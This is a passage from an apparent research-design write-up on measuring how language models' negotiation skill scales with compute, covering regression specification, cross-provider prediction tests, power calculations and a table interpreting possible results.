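- α is a constant that sets the starting level.
- Cᵢ is the model's training compute, so β₁ is the change in skill for ten times the compute when the other terms stay the same.
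- Gᵢ is its general-factor score, calculated from benchmarks without any bargaining, and β₂ is the change for one extra unit.
- Tᵢ is its release date in years, and β₃ is the change per year.
- u₍ₚ₎ is the amount by which models from provider p do better or worse than the other terms predict.
- εᵢ is whatever remains, including chance.

A second regression, with value created in place of B, would show whether the same influences matter there.

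Scale can improve bargaining skill even when the equation's compute coefficient, β₁, is zero. Suppose ten times the compute raises the general factor, G, by one unit, each unit adds 5 points of bargaining skill, and compute has no other effect. Scale then causes the entire gain, but a regression with both terms would find β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 5. To test the size and causal claims, the researcher should therefore fit the ladders without G. Adding G afterwards shows whether compute works through whatever the benchmarks measure.

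Compute, release date and the general factor also tend to rise together, and Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a proxy for size. If the other terms explain 80% of the variance in G, the standard error of β₂ is

√(1 / (1 − 0.8)) = 2.2

times as large as it would be if they were unrelated. The ladders help because models of one family can have very different sizes and the same release date.

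LMArena ratings are a convenient choice for G, but Kearns cites evidence that selective reporting by companies has distorted comparisons there. Scores that one independent team collected from every model under the same conditions would be more reliable.

### Predicting a provider that the fit has not seen

A regression can fit its own data well and still predict poorly for new language models. A harder test is to leave out one provider, fit the regression on the rest, and predict the bargaining scores of the missing provider's models. The researcher repeats this for every provider, once with the general factor and once with release date alone. The regression must omit the provider term u, because the researcher can't estimate it for a provider whose results are missing.

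Release date is the right rival because old and new models differ on almost everything, which inflates correlations between benchmarks. If the general factor predicts bargaining no better than the calendar does, it adds little for a customer who already knows which model is newer. If the typical error is 6 points with date and 5 with the general factor, the squared error falls by

1 − 5²/6² = 31%

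That would be a useful improvement if it held for most providers. With six providers and no real difference between the methods, the general factor would win for all six by chance about once in 64 trials and for at least five about 11% of the time, so five wins would be weak evidence. These probabilities are approximate because the fits share most of their data.

The comparison between the general factor and release date should use the commercial models. The models in a size ladder may all have the same release date, in which case date can't distinguish them and the general factor would outperform it too easily. On the ladders, the general factor should be compared with compute instead.

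*Benchmark Factory* gives a small example of prediction across providers. Its method accepted benchmarks based on runs with Claude models, and those benchmarks then ranked GPT-5.5 above GPT-5.4, matching their order of release. But this is only one pair of models, and without one of the five task groups the lead shrank to 3.4 points and could have been chance (p = 0.07).

### How many negotiations

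To compare two models against the same opponents, a researcher needs roughly

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

negotiations for each. Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and σ is the standard deviation of the surplus share from one negotiation to the next. The value z₁ = 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ, known as 80% power. For a difference of 5 points and a standard deviation of 25,

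n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 5² = 392

For 30 models, that makes 11,760 negotiations, fewer than the 15,000 in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues.

The standard deviation depends on the game, and so does the number of negotiations needed per model. In PieArena, it was 13 points for a contractor's price, which would require about 106 negotiations per model, and 27 points for a job offer, which would require 457. In the supply game, the standard deviation of the buyer's share was 29 points among mid-tier models and 44 among baseline models, which would require about 535 and 1,230 negotiations per model. Those figures mix different models and different costs of delay, so a controlled comparison would need fewer. Still, small models may need more games than large ones because their results vary more.

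If both models play the same scenarios and their results have a correlation of 0.4 across scenarios, the number needed falls by 40%, to 235 for each model.

The negotiations also have to be independent. Playing 40 scenarios ten times each doesn't give the information of 400 separate scenarios, because some scenarios may suit one model. If a fifth of the variance in the difference between two models comes from the scenario, the 400 games are worth only

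400 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2) = 143

independent ones. New scenarios are therefore more valuable than repeats.

### Why more games cannot replace more models

The calculation above shows how to tell two particular models apart, but the claims about scale concern models in general. Models of the same size can bargain differently for many reasons, such as their training data. Playing more games measures each model more precisely but doesn't remove those differences.

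Suppose that, after allowing for compute, models differ in bargaining skill with a standard deviation τ of 6 points. With k models and n negotiations for each, the standard error of the slope is approximately

√(τ² + σ²/n) / (s√k)

where s is the standard deviation of log₁₀ compute across the models. If s is 1 and σ is 25, the results are:

| Models | Negotiations per model | Total negotiations | Standard error of the slope |
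|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 392 | 4,704 | 1.77 |
| 12 | 784 | 9,408 | 1.75 |
| 12 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.73 |
| 24 | 392 | 9,408 | 1.25 |

Doubling the number of games barely changes the error in the estimated effect of scale, while doubling the number of models cuts it by almost 30% for the same number of negotiations. A study with 12 models and a million games could show very precisely which of those 12 bargains best, but its estimate of the effect of scale would still be imprecise.

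Similarly, testing the correlation claim takes about 29 independent models to detect a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power, however many games each model plays. The 0.93 correlation between bargaining and academic knowledge had a wide interval because it came from at most nine models. Adding more model sizes from one provider can't fully replace adding more providers, because scale may help one company's models more than another's.

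### What each result would mean

The table is for a researcher who set the smallest important effect at 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Each conclusion applies only to the range of model sizes and the kinds of game tested. The results for value created and value claimed can fall in different rows.

| Result | What it supports or refutes |
|---|---|
| Skill rises by at least 5 points in ladders with the same tuning, for most providers | Supports the size claim |
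| It also rises across pre-training snapshots of the same models | Supports the causal claim |
| The whole interval for the ladders' slope lies below 5 points | Refutes the size claim, and the causal claim with it, at the strength stated in advance |
| The slope disappears when models have a calculator and broken runs are left out | Supports the size claim for avoiding errors, but not for bargaining skill itself |
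| Only one provider's ladder rises | Supports the size claim for that family alone |
| The general factor predicts missing providers clearly better than date does | Supports the correlation claim |
| The general factor predicts them no better than date does | Leaves the correlation claim without support beyond the shared trend over time |
| Newer commercial models do better, but the ladders are flat | Supports the release claim and points to post-training or better algorithms as the cause |
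| The ladders rise, but commercial models don't improve with compute | Supports the size claim when tuning is equal, and suggests that post-training outweighs size in products |
| Value created rises with compute, but value claimed doesn't | Supports the size claim for finding better deals, but not for winning a larger share |
| The interval for the slope includes both 0 and 5 points | Settles nothing, so the researcher needs more models |
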